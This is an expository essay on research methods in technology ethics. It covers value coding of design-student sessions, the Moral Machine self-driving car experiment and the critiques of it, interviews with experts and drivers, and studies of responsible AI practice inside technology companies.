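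Chivukula, Gray and Brier (2019), in *Analyzing Value Discovery in Design Decisions Through Ethicography*, added a layer of analysis for values. They gave eight groups of three design students 45 minutes for a design task. Four groups redesigned a charity's website to increase donations after a hurricane "by any means necessary". The other four redesigned an online pharmacy to manipulate customers into buying the store's own brand. The researchers then labelled each turn in the conversation with the value it reflected, starting from a published list that includes privacy and trust but also usability.

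With that list, values appeared everywhere, and the links showed how the same value could serve opposite ends. Several charity groups wanted to inform donors with a progress bar. One of them considered inflating the average donation to make people feel guilty. Another put the bar at the bottom of the page, in case donors stopped giving once they saw the charity had reached its goal. In the pharmacy task, a student who had helped design a time-limited sale said, "I feel so dirty," but the group also reasoned, "We get paid the big bucks for this."

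Chivukula and Gray (2024), in *Quant-Ethico*, scored each turn in the conversations from the charity task. A turn scores +2 if it openly favours users, +1 if it does so implicitly, −1 if it is implicitly manipulative, −2 if it is openly manipulative, and 0 otherwise. They added up each of the 12 students' scores over ten-minute or two-minute intervals and plotted the totals.

The plots show patterns that a reader of the transcript could easily miss. In one group, most of the ethical disagreement occurred between the tenth and thirtieth minutes. In the first half of that period, one student scored below zero while the other two scored above zero, but that student then led the group in a more user-centred direction. Participants might not remember such a reversal in an interview. The method also records neutral turns, so a researcher can calculate what share of a conversation concerned ethics.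 Lee and colleagues had 19 activities but no total to compare them with.

Adding the scores loses a lot of information, however. Suppose a student makes five openly manipulative suggestions and ten remarks that implicitly favour users. The total is −10 + 10 = 0, the same as for someone who never spoke. If an open intention counted 3 instead of 2, the total would be −5. Whether this student looks neutral or manipulative therefore depends on a weight chosen by convention.

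The size of a score also reflects how open an intention is, regardless of how much harm it could do. The suggestion "Maybe instead of donate, we can use more persuasive term" scored −2, and an open proposal to publish a false average donation could score no lower. Chivukula and Gray report no figure for how often two coders agreed, although they say the numbers rest on intensive qualitative coding. They also use the plots to name types of designer, such as the "User's Advocate" and the "Stakeholder's Pet". These labels come from 45 minutes on one task, and the same student might behave differently with another brief or other teammates. It is safer to use the plots to find moments worth reading closely, as Chivukula and Gray themselves recommend.

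Scores like these suit comparisons in which the task and the coding stay the same. In *Understanding Ethical Thinking in Design Education*, Ahuja and Kumar (2024) used linkography on sessions that 15 students held before and after a two-hour workshop on persuasive design and dark patterns (interfaces that trick users). They report that the training can affect how designers generate ideas and narrow them down. Such a study can show a change in what students consider during an exercise, though some of the change may come from having done a similar exercise before.

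It is less clear what the scores would show about a real workplace. The charity and pharmacy briefs were designed to provoke ethical choices, so the number of those choices is weak evidence of how often they arise without such a brief. If someone had recorded the neural-device team and applied the 2024 scheme, a coder might well have given +1 to each remark about helping doctors understand the device. The APR Lab would then have had a positive ethics score for conversations in which Lee and colleagues heard no ethics. To decide between the two results, a researcher would have to ask the engineers why they wanted doctors to understand the device, and so would again be prompting them.

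## Whom a self-driving car should spare: forty million votes and forty-six interviews

Like the design students in those recorded sessions, people in studies of self-driving cars have faced moral choices written by researchers, but in far larger numbers. In June 2016 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other universities opened the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors invented crashes and asked what the car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have since described similar crashes to people who build and regulate these cars, and asked for their reasons.

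### How clicks became preferences

In each crash the car could not stop in time and would kill one of two groups, depending on whether it swerved or stayed on course. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from twenty types that included a baby, a doctor, a homeless person and a cat. The visitor clicked on one of the two outcomes, the only answers the site offered.

The researchers wanted to compare nine preferences. Six were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the less fit, and people of high social status over people of low status. Every session included two crashes testing each of these six. The other three preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers, for sparing people crossing legally over jaywalkers, and for staying on course over swerving. The software varied these three at random in every crash,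 and generated a thirteenth crash entirely at random.

A visitor who saves a child crossing legally and lets an old jaywalker die may be thinking of age or of the law, and one click is not enough to tell which. But the software assigned legality at random, so children crossed legally about as often as old people did. Over millions of choices, the influence of the law averages out, leaving the influence of age. This is the idea behind conjoint analysis, a standard way to work out how much each feature matters from people's choices between whole packages of features.

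The result for each feature is its average marginal component effect. For age, this is the probability that visitors spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones, averaged over the other features of the crashes. Awad and colleagues found a difference of 0.49. Because the car spares exactly one side, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the younger side in about 74.5% of these crashes.

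An average of this kind does not show how many people hold the view. An effect of 0.49 could arise if nearly everyone favours the young but sometimes gives more weight to something else, and so saves them in about three crashes out of four. It could also arise if 49% of visitors always save the young and the other 51% think age irrelevant. The second group, deciding on other grounds, would save the young about half the time by chance, so the young would be saved in 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.745 of crashes. The effect would be the same even though most visitors think that age should not count.

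### What people chose, and where

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also favoured women, athletes and executives, but less strongly. When the researchers compared single characters with an ordinary adult, visitors were most inclined to spare a baby, a girl, a boy or a pregnant woman. They were slightly more inclined to spare a dog than a criminal.

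To compare countries, Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put them on a common scale and grouped countries with similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and stronger in the Southern one, where people also favoured women and the fit more strongly and cared less about putting humans before pets. These differences are relative to other countries, so a weaker preference for the young does not mean a preference for the old.

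Some of the differences follow national conditions. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and visitors from countries with strong legal institutions were harder on jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable even though visitors chose to take part. The patterns are reasonable support for comparisons between countries, but weaker support for claims about what share of a population holds a view, since the researchers concede that the visitors were probably close to the "tech-savvy" public that takes an interest in driverless cars.

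The preference for sparing the young conflicts with ethical guidelines for automated driving that a German government commission issued in 2017. The guidelines forbid distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not conclude that Germany should change this rule, but they warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

### Adding a third answer

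Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that much of the apparent preference for treating people unequally came from the way the question was asked. People who must choose between killing a man and killing a woman cannot answer that sex should make no difference.

In their first study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered one question for each feature. Some had two options, as on the website, and the rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. With only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when equal treatment was offered, 97.9% chose it.

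The two figures measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone who thinks sex is irrelevant but has to choose may follow a faint inclination to save the woman. A count of forced choices gives that inclination the same weight as a conviction.

The first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, so people may have preferred the gentler wording. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed it over people who broke it.

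In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of lives and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. Because participants had to choose between the two, the study could not measure how many wanted neither.

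Bigman and Gray add a thought experiment about race, which the Moral Machine did not test. If the site had made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a bias. Nobody would infer that the public wants cars to discriminate by race, and they ask why the same inference should be any more valid for sex, age or class.

### The reply, and the sliders

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues accept that the way researchers measure preferences can change the results. They defend their own method because it shows how much a feature weighs when something else is at stake, which a separate question about each feature does not show. The results for women support this. When Bigman and Gray's forced question isolated gender, 87.7% of respondents chose to spare women, but the preference for women was weak in the Moral Machine, where other things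 always varied too.

They also argue that visitors could express a belief in equality by ignoring age whenever they clicked, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so. But it would have vanished only if nearly all visitors had ignored age. As the calculation above shows, the effect can be 0.49 even when just over half of visitors ignore age completely.

Their objection about wording is stronger. The option to "treat equally" could just as accurately have been worded as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray's second study used wording between these two, which lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. For age, support fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. The size of the majority for equality therefore depends heavily on a few words, though large majorities still chose equality for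 gender, fitness and status.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from a page that visitors could open after the thirteen crashes. It had a slider for each of the nine preferences, which visitors could drag towards either side or to the middle. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position on sparing women, the fit and pedestrians and on staying on course, four preferences that had been weak in the crashes. The sliders for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally leaned clearly to one side. The two measures differed only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the crashes but most often asked for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the crashes had exposed a bias that visitors would not want cars to act on.

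The slider data are good evidence that the preference for the young is more than a product of the forced choice. But they are not neutral, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own clicks, and people tend to stay near a starting point. Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with only the people who had moved the relevant slider. But those sliders had also started at estimated positions, and the people moving them had just decided who should die in thirteen crashes.

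### Equal treatment is not yet an instruction

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, found a gap in the third answer. When a car is about to hit either a man or a woman, "treat them equally" does not determine what the car should do. They propose the word "impartiality", in a sense they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A choice is impartial with respect to a feature if that feature has no influence on it. Impartiality only excludes certain reasons for a choice, so the programmer needs a further rule to decide what the car does.

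Different impartial rules can lead to different deaths. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate from one crash to the next. Staying on course kills whoever is in the way, so it gives the two people neither an equal chance nor an equal outcome. Rules can also be combined. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it goes straight, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A random choice among all three paths could still kill both. A sensible programmer would have the car rule out going straight and then choose at random between the other two paths.

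Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants three dilemmas, about gender, status and age, and in each the third option was one of these three rules. Each participant judged all nine combinations. Overall, they chose the impartial option 68% of the time. The share was 76% when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice and 61% when it meant alternation. It varied more between dilemmas, from 90% for gender to 74% for status and 41% for age. The sample is small, but the study shows that people who want equal treatment care how a car carries it out.

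The question about age has now had several kinds of answer:

| Source | Answers people could give | Result for age |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, crashes | Spare one group or the other | About 75% of choices spared the young |
| Reply to Bigman and Gray, sliders | Any point between young and old | Answers leaned towards the young |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Young, old, or "treat equally" | 77% chose equality |
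| Bigman and Gray, second study | Young, old, or ignore age | 61% chose to ignore age |
| Paulo and colleagues | Young, old, or one impartial rule | 41% chose the rule, 59% the young |

No single row of the table shows the public's view of age. The samples differ as well as the wording, and Paulo and colleagues warn against a close comparison. But the table does show that the answer format determines which moral views people can express. In the first row, a person who thinks age is irrelevant has no way to say so. In the third, someone can support equality without noticing that an equal rule still kills children.

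Researchers have concluded that they should offer more answers. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of groups that discuss a car dilemma with an AI teammate, includes a "treat equally" option and calls this current best practice. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave people the same dilemmas once with the two original answers and once with a compromise and a reframed alternative added. A longer list lets people express more views, but, as with the Defining Issues Test, they can still choose only from answers that a researcher thought to write down.

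### Asking experts for their reasons

An interview lets people supply their own answers. In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts on automated vehicles, of whom 33 had worked directly on developing them and three worked at regulators. Each heard two vignettes. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewer gave no details about the pedestrians, but the experts could ask for any facts they thought mattered. In the second, a boulder falls in front of the car, which can either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian.

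After an expert answered, the interviewer changed the facts to see whether the answer would change. If an expert wanted the car to hit the boulder, the interviewer might say that the car now carried several people. In other variations, someone was pregnant, a person's age was different, or a pedestrian was on the wrong side of the road.

Thirteen experts kept their opinion on both vignettes and eight changed it on both. Six changed only on the first and two only on the second. Eleven wavered without committing, and six gave answers that the researchers call evasive. These counts are hard to interpret without the experts' reasons.

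Seventeen experts cited the number of lives, the most common reason. It matches one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, but the experts did not all mean the same thing by it. Participant 44 thought it obvious that one should save a thousand people over one. Participant 14 argued that software can predict a single person's movements better than a group's, so it is safer to give the group more room. Both would choose the same outcome in the Moral Machine, but only participant 14's reason would disappear if prediction software improved enough. Participant 36 rejected deciding by numbers because doctors may not kill a healthy person for organs that would save ten others.

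Ten experts appealed to traffic rules. Participant 31 would keep the car off the pavement no matter how many passengers died, because the pedestrian "has nothing to do with it". Participant 11 feared that a car allowed to break one rule would need an endless list of exceptions. Participant 41 disagreed with this reliance on rules, arguing that the concept of jaywalking is itself unethical because it takes public space away from people.

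Ten experts, including some of those already mentioned, considered who had accepted the risk. Participant 14 said that someone who rides in a self-driving car "has decided to take the risk of traveling", unlike a person on the pavement. This reasoning could explain why visitors to the Moral Machine slightly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, though their clicks cannot confirm it. Participant 45 applied the same reasoning to children in the car, because their parents had accepted the risk for them.

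Fewer experts gave the remaining reasons. Five would weigh the victims' character or value to society, and three would always protect the car's occupants. Participant 46 thought manufacturers would insist on this anyway. None of the five themes concerns gender, fitness or age, though an expert who asked about a pedestrian could have raised any of these characteristics.

Milford and colleagues say that six experts avoided the question even when pressed. One of them, participant 6, objected that "the car does not only have these two options" and wanted it to distribute risk according to several principles, which is a moral position about how to frame the problem. Participant 28 saw no correct answer and suggested that a car unable to identify anything should "throw a coin". This is close to the random rule that two-thirds of Paulo's participants accepted when it was offered as an option. An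 interview can record a view that nobody expected, but whoever codes the transcript may still classify it as "no answer".

The paper also acknowledges limits. Nearly all of the experts were Western or had worked for a long time in Western countries. Since each expert heard different changes to the scenario, no one can use the interviews to rank one reason above another. The paper nonetheless calls the opinions "broadly utilitarian", meaning concerned with the best overall outcome. The largest group, 17 of the 46 experts, is not a majority, and the interviewers may have helped to create it. Testing an opinion by putting more people in the car invites the expert to talk about numbers, and hinting that one pedestrian is on the wrong side of the road invites talk about rules. Experts may also have changed their answers to be agreeable, or kept them to avoid looking inconsistent.

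### Who decides when a car decides

*'That's just weird'* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, PLOS ONE, November 2025) draws on the same 46 interviews. It examines whether a car's decision to kill differs from a human driver's, a question the website left aside. Sixteen experts said the car does not really decide. One said that "decisions are not made by AI" but come from its designers, and others traced them to the training data. Some of the same people also worried that a car lacks gut feeling, empathy or intuition, and six worried that nobody can trace why an AI system acted as it did. Milford and colleagues note that these views are hard to reconcile, because if the programmers decide, someone ought to be able to find out what they decided.

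Several experts disliked the idea that all cars would act alike. Participant 17 said that human drivers in a dilemma would each do something different, whereas every car with the same software "will do one thing". If people spare the young in 75% of crashes and a manufacturer adopts the majority's choice as its rule, its cars will spare the young in every crash. Cars could instead choose at random in the same proportions as people, but Milford and colleagues think that pure randomness would also be ethically problematic. Participant 5, by contrast, welcomed the need to write principles down in code because it would remove the inconsistencies of human reasoning.

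Other experts preferred the machine to a human driver. Participant 24 thought that a driver with half a second to react acts on reflex and makes no real decision. Participant 45 thought that bereaved families might find a death easier to accept with no "face to blame". But participant 5 said that a programmed response involves a kind of intent that a reflex lacks, and participant 29 would hold cars to a higher standard because they have more information and more time.

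The experts did not see themselves as moral authorities. *Bearing the weight* (Milford, Elger and Shaw, 2024) covers the 24 experts in the project who were based in Switzerland. Twelve accepted that engineers like themselves carry some moral responsibility for how the cars behave. Only one had thought systematically about the basis of their own moral views, and eleven traced their views to their upbringing. Many did not want their personal values in the software and hoped for a clear, simple framework from industry or government. When asked an open question about ethical problems, 15 brought up collisions, but six of those 15 thought such cases too rare to take seriously.

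### Overtaking a cyclist

Crashes in which a car must choose between two fatal outcomes may be rare, but smaller conflicts happen on every journey. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts, 12 of them academics, about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including safety, traffic law, fairness, comfort, efficiency, emissions and local custom.

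They then showed the experts a video in which a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. Should the car wait behind the cyclist or break the rule?

Most of the experts who gave an opinion on what the car should do favoured overtaking. Only one, the sole specialist in law, said explicitly that it should stay behind. Experts cited safety for both choices. Some thought the car would stay behind the cyclist to avoid a risky manoeuvre. Others argued that a car that follows a cyclist for a long time makes the cyclist nervous, frustrates drivers behind it and so creates danger. If a survey had asked these experts which value matters most, many could have ticked "safety" and still disagreed about what the car should do.

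The case also helps to interpret what Milford's experts said about rules. One of them would not program a car to cross a double yellow line into a lane where it doesn't belong and hit somebody there. Suryana's experts would let a car cross the same kind of line to pass a cyclist with room to spare. A person can consistently hold both views, because the rule exists to keep people safe and only the first crossing defeats that purpose. Both crossings would have to get the same score for "respect for traffic law".

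Suryana and colleagues use these answers to build a framework that puts safety first and permits breaking the law when strict obedience would damage other important values. The evidence for that order is thin. Their main question about the video was what the people in the scene would do next, so the experts who said what the car should do did so unprompted. Several assumed that the passenger would take the wheel. The description also mentioned the meeting and the empty lane, which made efficiency an obvious point to raise. The study does show that one everyday manoeuvre involves many considerations, few of which are among the website's nine preferences.

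### The drivers

The participants in these studies were either bystanders to the technology or its makers. For *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues instead interviewed four truck drivers and five Uber or Lyft drivers, mostly students, between December 2019 and March 2020. They asked about hard moments on the road, whether self-driving technology is fair, and whether the drivers liked their jobs.

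Earlier research with experts had described driving jobs as unsatisfying and possibly unhealthy, so losing them might even be a gain if other work was available. The truck drivers spoke of the joy of driving, and most interviewees saw the work as good for themselves and for society, though one Uber or Lyft driver called it "a very, very sad career" for anyone who depended on it full-time. Interviewees also described parts of the job besides driving. A driver can step in or call for help when one passenger threatens another, and one said that some passengers use Uber "as their therapist". A truck driver said she would not let her children ride a school bus without a driver.

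These concerns about livelihoods and who looks after passengers are moral, and asking which of two groups a car should hit could not reveal them. Nine interviews cannot show how common they are. Dubljević and colleagues justify the number by citing the study of saturation in Ghana and Nigeria, but that study's participants resembled one another, while students who drive for extra money and career truckers have different things to lose.

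The interviews are also dated, since almost all the drivers expected automation to be at least ten years away. In 2026, Quartz's *autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy* reported that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in half a dozen American cities and expected to pass a million by the end of the year. An Uber driver in one of those cities would probably answer the question about career plans differently now. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), the researcher Leah Kaplan repeats one of the drivers' points, that people amazed by a driverless car easily forget "the other pieces that the driver was providing". *It's not just a matter of getting technology into buses* studies the current work of ten Portuguese bus drivers to anticipate what automated buses would change. Their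 company had planned to test such buses, but the pilot was cancelled because of the pandemic.

### What a car should do

None of this settles on its own how to program a car, because moving from what people prefer to what is right requires a moral premise (the is-ought problem again). The researchers largely accept this. Awad and colleagues say that the public's preferences need not decide policy, but that people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find repugnant. This is an argument about acceptance, and people can accept an unjust rule. Awad and colleagues also think it extremely unlikely that policymakers would act on the preferences recorded about social status. Bigman and Gray want to set aside more of the responses. Both sides use moral judgment to decide which results to heed.

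The experts' opinions have no special authority either. Skill in motion planning does not make someone right about whose life matters more, and three of the 46 would have the car protect its occupants no matter the harm to others. But other people can test a reason on a new case, which they can't do with a vote. For example, one principle is that whoever accepts the risk of car travel should bear it before a bystander does. This seems fair when the passenger is an adult, but less fair when the passenger is six years old. Participant 45 answered that the parents accepted the risk, which will not convince everyone. The principle could be limited to adults, but then the car would have to detect whether there are children on board and, if the same concern extends to pedestrians, on the pavement.

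The crash scenarios are misleading about whether a car can know such things. In the Moral Machine, the car recognised every character and foresaw every death with complete certainty, which Awad and colleagues call technologically unrealistic. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* argues that debates of this kind rest on problematic expectations of the technology. A car that cannot reliably tell a child from a short adult cannot reliably give priority to children, however many people vote for it. Bigman and Gray count this in favour of their view, since a car that fails to detect age and class ignores them without being programmed to.

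Some writers on the ethics of these cars recommend what *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a "hybrid" method, which combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgment. This is a sensible way to collect considerations, and each group can notice things the other misses. But someone still has to decide when the two disagree, as they do over age. The German commission forbade distinctions by age, while many members of the public would spare the child in most of the formats researchers have tried. A government that keeps the German rule has to defend it by argument and, judging by the surveys, can expect more resistance over age than over gender or social status.

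## Ethics work inside technology companies

Many engineers who work on self-driving cars told interviewers that they did not want their own values in the software and hoped industry or government would supply a framework. Large technology companies now employ people to do that kind of work, in a field known as responsible AI that covers fairness, transparency, safety and similar concerns in AI products. They test products for bias, write guidelines and advise product teams. Most published research on this work relies on interviews with these staff.

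### What 161 studies can establish

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys (201 respondents) and 26 used workshops (12 participants). Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments.

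The averages give a rough idea of study size at best. A few surveys had around a thousand respondents, which pulls the survey average well above what was typical. The interview figures can't all be right. Deng and colleagues report between 12 and 55 participants, with an average of 27 and a standard deviation of 25.79, but the standard deviation for that range and average can be at most about 20.5.

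When this many teams hear about the same obstacle, it is unlikely to be limited to one company. How common it is remains much less certain. More than 120 of the papers mention a lack of organisational support, but the number of papers doesn't measure how common the problem is, and researchers who ask about obstacles will usually hear about some. The evidence is weakest on remedies. Finding out whether a checklist or a course changes what developers do requires comparing developers who had it with similar ones who did not, and almost no one has done this.

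The studies also cover few places. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Deng and colleagues put the share of papers with American participants at about 80% in one passage and 38% in another. They also cite a comparison by Di Di, in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow regional income gaps. Deng and colleagues interpret the Chinese answers as low awareness of responsible AI. But wanting to reduce regional inequality is a moral concern, and a researcher with a different list of concerns might have counted it as awareness.

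### More awareness, and the same obstacles

Deng and colleagues use "awareness" to mean recognising that concerns such as fairness exist and matter to the organisation, whether or not a person works on them. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers often met developers who had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and some who believed their work raised no such issues. Participants in later studies could more often explain why these concerns matter. Developers in the early studies found bias "by happenstance" or tested for it because one colleague insisted, while some companies in the later studies had regular procedures for fairness testing and employed AI ethics specialists.

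Part of this trend could come from whom researchers interview. There were more responsible AI jobs in 2024 than in 2019, so a 2024 study could more easily recruit people who held them. Interviewees would then show more awareness even if no individual developer had changed.

Vaast's *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025) avoids much of this problem by drawing on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 more in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the 2023 round went back to the same 26 people. If so, some must have given several interviews, or other developers also took part. The 26 thought AI ethics had come to be treated as more important, whatever their own experience of working on it.

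When researchers return to the same people, a change in the sample can't explain the result, but other explanations remain. The participants had three more years of experience and had seen the public excitement over generative AI. Anyone who had since left the field may have been harder to reach. Participants were also describing a shift in the attitudes around them, and could have drawn on headlines as well as their own teams. Vaast was mainly interested in moral ambivalence, where reasonable arguments support opposite courses of action. Developers can become more aware of such decisions without finding them any easier.

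Practitioners' skills in handling ethical issues lag behind their awareness of them. Across more than 120 papers, even people whose jobs include responsible AI lack expertise or training. Software for testing fairness offers many metrics, and practitioners often can't tell them apart. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then picked some to justify the model.

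Responsible AI teams have too few people, and product teams set the timetable, so a test for bias may get only a few days before a launch. Start-ups struggle more than large companies. More than 100 papers also report that guidelines and tools are too abstract to use, and a 2024 survey of over 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe found the same difficulty. A course on fairness metrics would help staff apply the guidelines and tools, but it would not move a launch date. The anti-trafficking interviews also gave reason to doubt that there is a single "gap" between principle and practice.

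### Why ethics staff had to produce a number

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for why companies that pay for ethics staff give them so little help. They spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, listed 85 people to interview, and found others through referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25 by video, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and 24 had graduate degrees. The 25 included four people who worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics, whom the researchers interviewed to learn how colleagues see ethics staff.

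Participants said that product teams were mostly agreeable. Colleagues told them the work mattered, but then ran out of time for it before the launch. Ethics staff usually had no authority to delay a product and no budget to replace a flawed dataset, so they had to persuade a product manager. One participant, whom the researchers call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to "help you make a better product".

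Ali and colleagues trace much of this to metrics. Many technology companies set their priorities by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or the number of monthly users. Each team has smaller targets that contribute to these metrics, and managers judge employees by their contribution to the targets. Someone who spends a month on a fairness problem may have no measurable contribution to report. A participant called Dave had once heard that if the chief executive made ethics or fairness a North Star metric, it "would have just changed everything".

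Several participants were therefore trying to define metrics for fairness or ethics. When they recommended software that shows how well a model works for different groups, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The software might show that a model is right for 91% of one group and 84% of another. Whether that gap is acceptable depends on what the model decides and who is harmed by its errors, and participants often found no legal standard to settle it.

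James, a doctoral student, had a harder task as an intern at a company that made its money from engagement, meaning how much people use a platform. His team had to find evidence linking the platform to harm in the outside world, strong enough to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing its users down. He saw no such evidence while he was there.

The benefits of ethics work can be harder to measure than its effects on product use. Suppose a company tests a warning message by showing it to half of a group of users. If the message cuts the share who are active on a given day from 50% to 49.5%, the company needs about 157,000 users in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the message also halves a serious harm that affects one user in 100,000, the same chance of detecting that benefit requires about 4.7 million users in each half. The company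 must also be able to observe the harm, which may happen months later and away from the platform. A company that acts only on measured effects will detect the drop in activity, miss the reduction in harm, and remove the message.

Ethics staff had to rely on personal persuasion, which put them at risk. One participant, Sam, said that "being very loud about putting more brakes on it" was risky. Another participant, Dave, left a company because he expected to be the one who had to report a problem near a launch, with no protection if he did. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on. James, for example, had three bosses in three months. Many participants thought that people from marginalised groups faced the most pressure.

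Ali and colleagues describe these companies as decoupled. In research on organisations, decoupling means that formal policies have little connection with daily practice, or that people carry out the policies but this has little effect on the intended outcome. The theory predicts the second kind where outcomes are hard to measure. Decoupling does not require anyone to be insincere, and ethics staff did sometimes get products changed, but their success depended on who happened to be on the team.

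Participants knew at first hand what engineers asked them and how deadlines affected their advice, so the interviews support those parts of the account better than the claim that metrics caused the neglect. That claim is an inference, because the study includes no comparison with a company that had made ethics a North Star metric. If a company did this, then under Goodhart's law its teams might raise the number without reducing harm.

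Some managers may also not know that the ethics staff exist, in which case they can't weigh the staff's advice against their targets. Ali and colleagues messaged ten product managers they knew at large companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

### What has changed since those interviews

Companies have since built more of the formal structure that most of those participants lacked. A few of the participants had already described compulsory impact assessments at the start of a project, followed by committee review for sensitive uses. Deng and colleagues report that by 2024 and 2025, leading companies were adopting compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. For some staff, good documentation of a model's performance had become a key performance indicator, a number their employer uses to judge their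 work.

This gives some ethics work the standing in company metrics that Dave's colleagues lacked, but it rewards producing documents rather than avoiding harm. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were becoming "check-the-box" exercises. Specialist roles have also become more common, though people in them still report having far fewer staff than product teams.

Commercial priorities still seem to shape much of the ethics work inside technology companies. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) examines why companies consult stakeholders, meaning people who use a system, are affected by it or otherwise have an interest in it. In 56 guidance documents from governments, civil society and international bodies, the reasons included giving affected people more power and anticipating risks. A survey of 130 AI practitioners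 and interviews with ten of them found that, in practice, companies consulted people mainly for commercial reasons, such as value to customers and legal compliance. This fits the account by Ali and colleagues, which is earlier and based on a different method.

Regulation gives ethics staff an argument that managers already understand. Most participants in the earlier interviews expected financial penalties to make leaders take ethics seriously, and practitioners in later studies won support by pointing to rules that were not yet in force. Deng and colleagues warn that companies may respond with "symbolic compliance", adopting procedures that satisfy a regulator without changing the product.

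The research is a poor guide to the companies that build the most powerful models. Most of the 161 studies concern predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may create different problems.

### What surveys add

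Four of the reviewed surveys compared how practitioners rank different concerns, and according to Deng and colleagues privacy came first in all of them. The surveys contradict one another on fairness and transparency. Practitioners ranked both fairly high in a 2023 survey by Arif Ali Khan and colleagues and in that of Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. Both came lower, behind concerns such as reliability and safety, in a 2024 survey by Aastha Pant and colleagues and in that of Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*

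Deng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in context and sampling, but the questions also differed. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to pick the five values, out of 12, that they thought most important for AI systems in general. Olson and colleagues asked 217 software practitioners which ethical concerns they associated with their own software. The developer of a calendar app could sincerely answer that fairness is among the most important values for AI but is not a concern in the calendar, which would raise fairness in the first ranking and lower it in the second.

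The agreement on privacy is also hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues link it to privacy law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, through which many European practitioners first encountered these concerns. Practitioners may rank privacy first because they believe it matters most morally, or because companies can be fined for violating it. An interviewer could ask them which reason applies, since the ranking alone does not show it.

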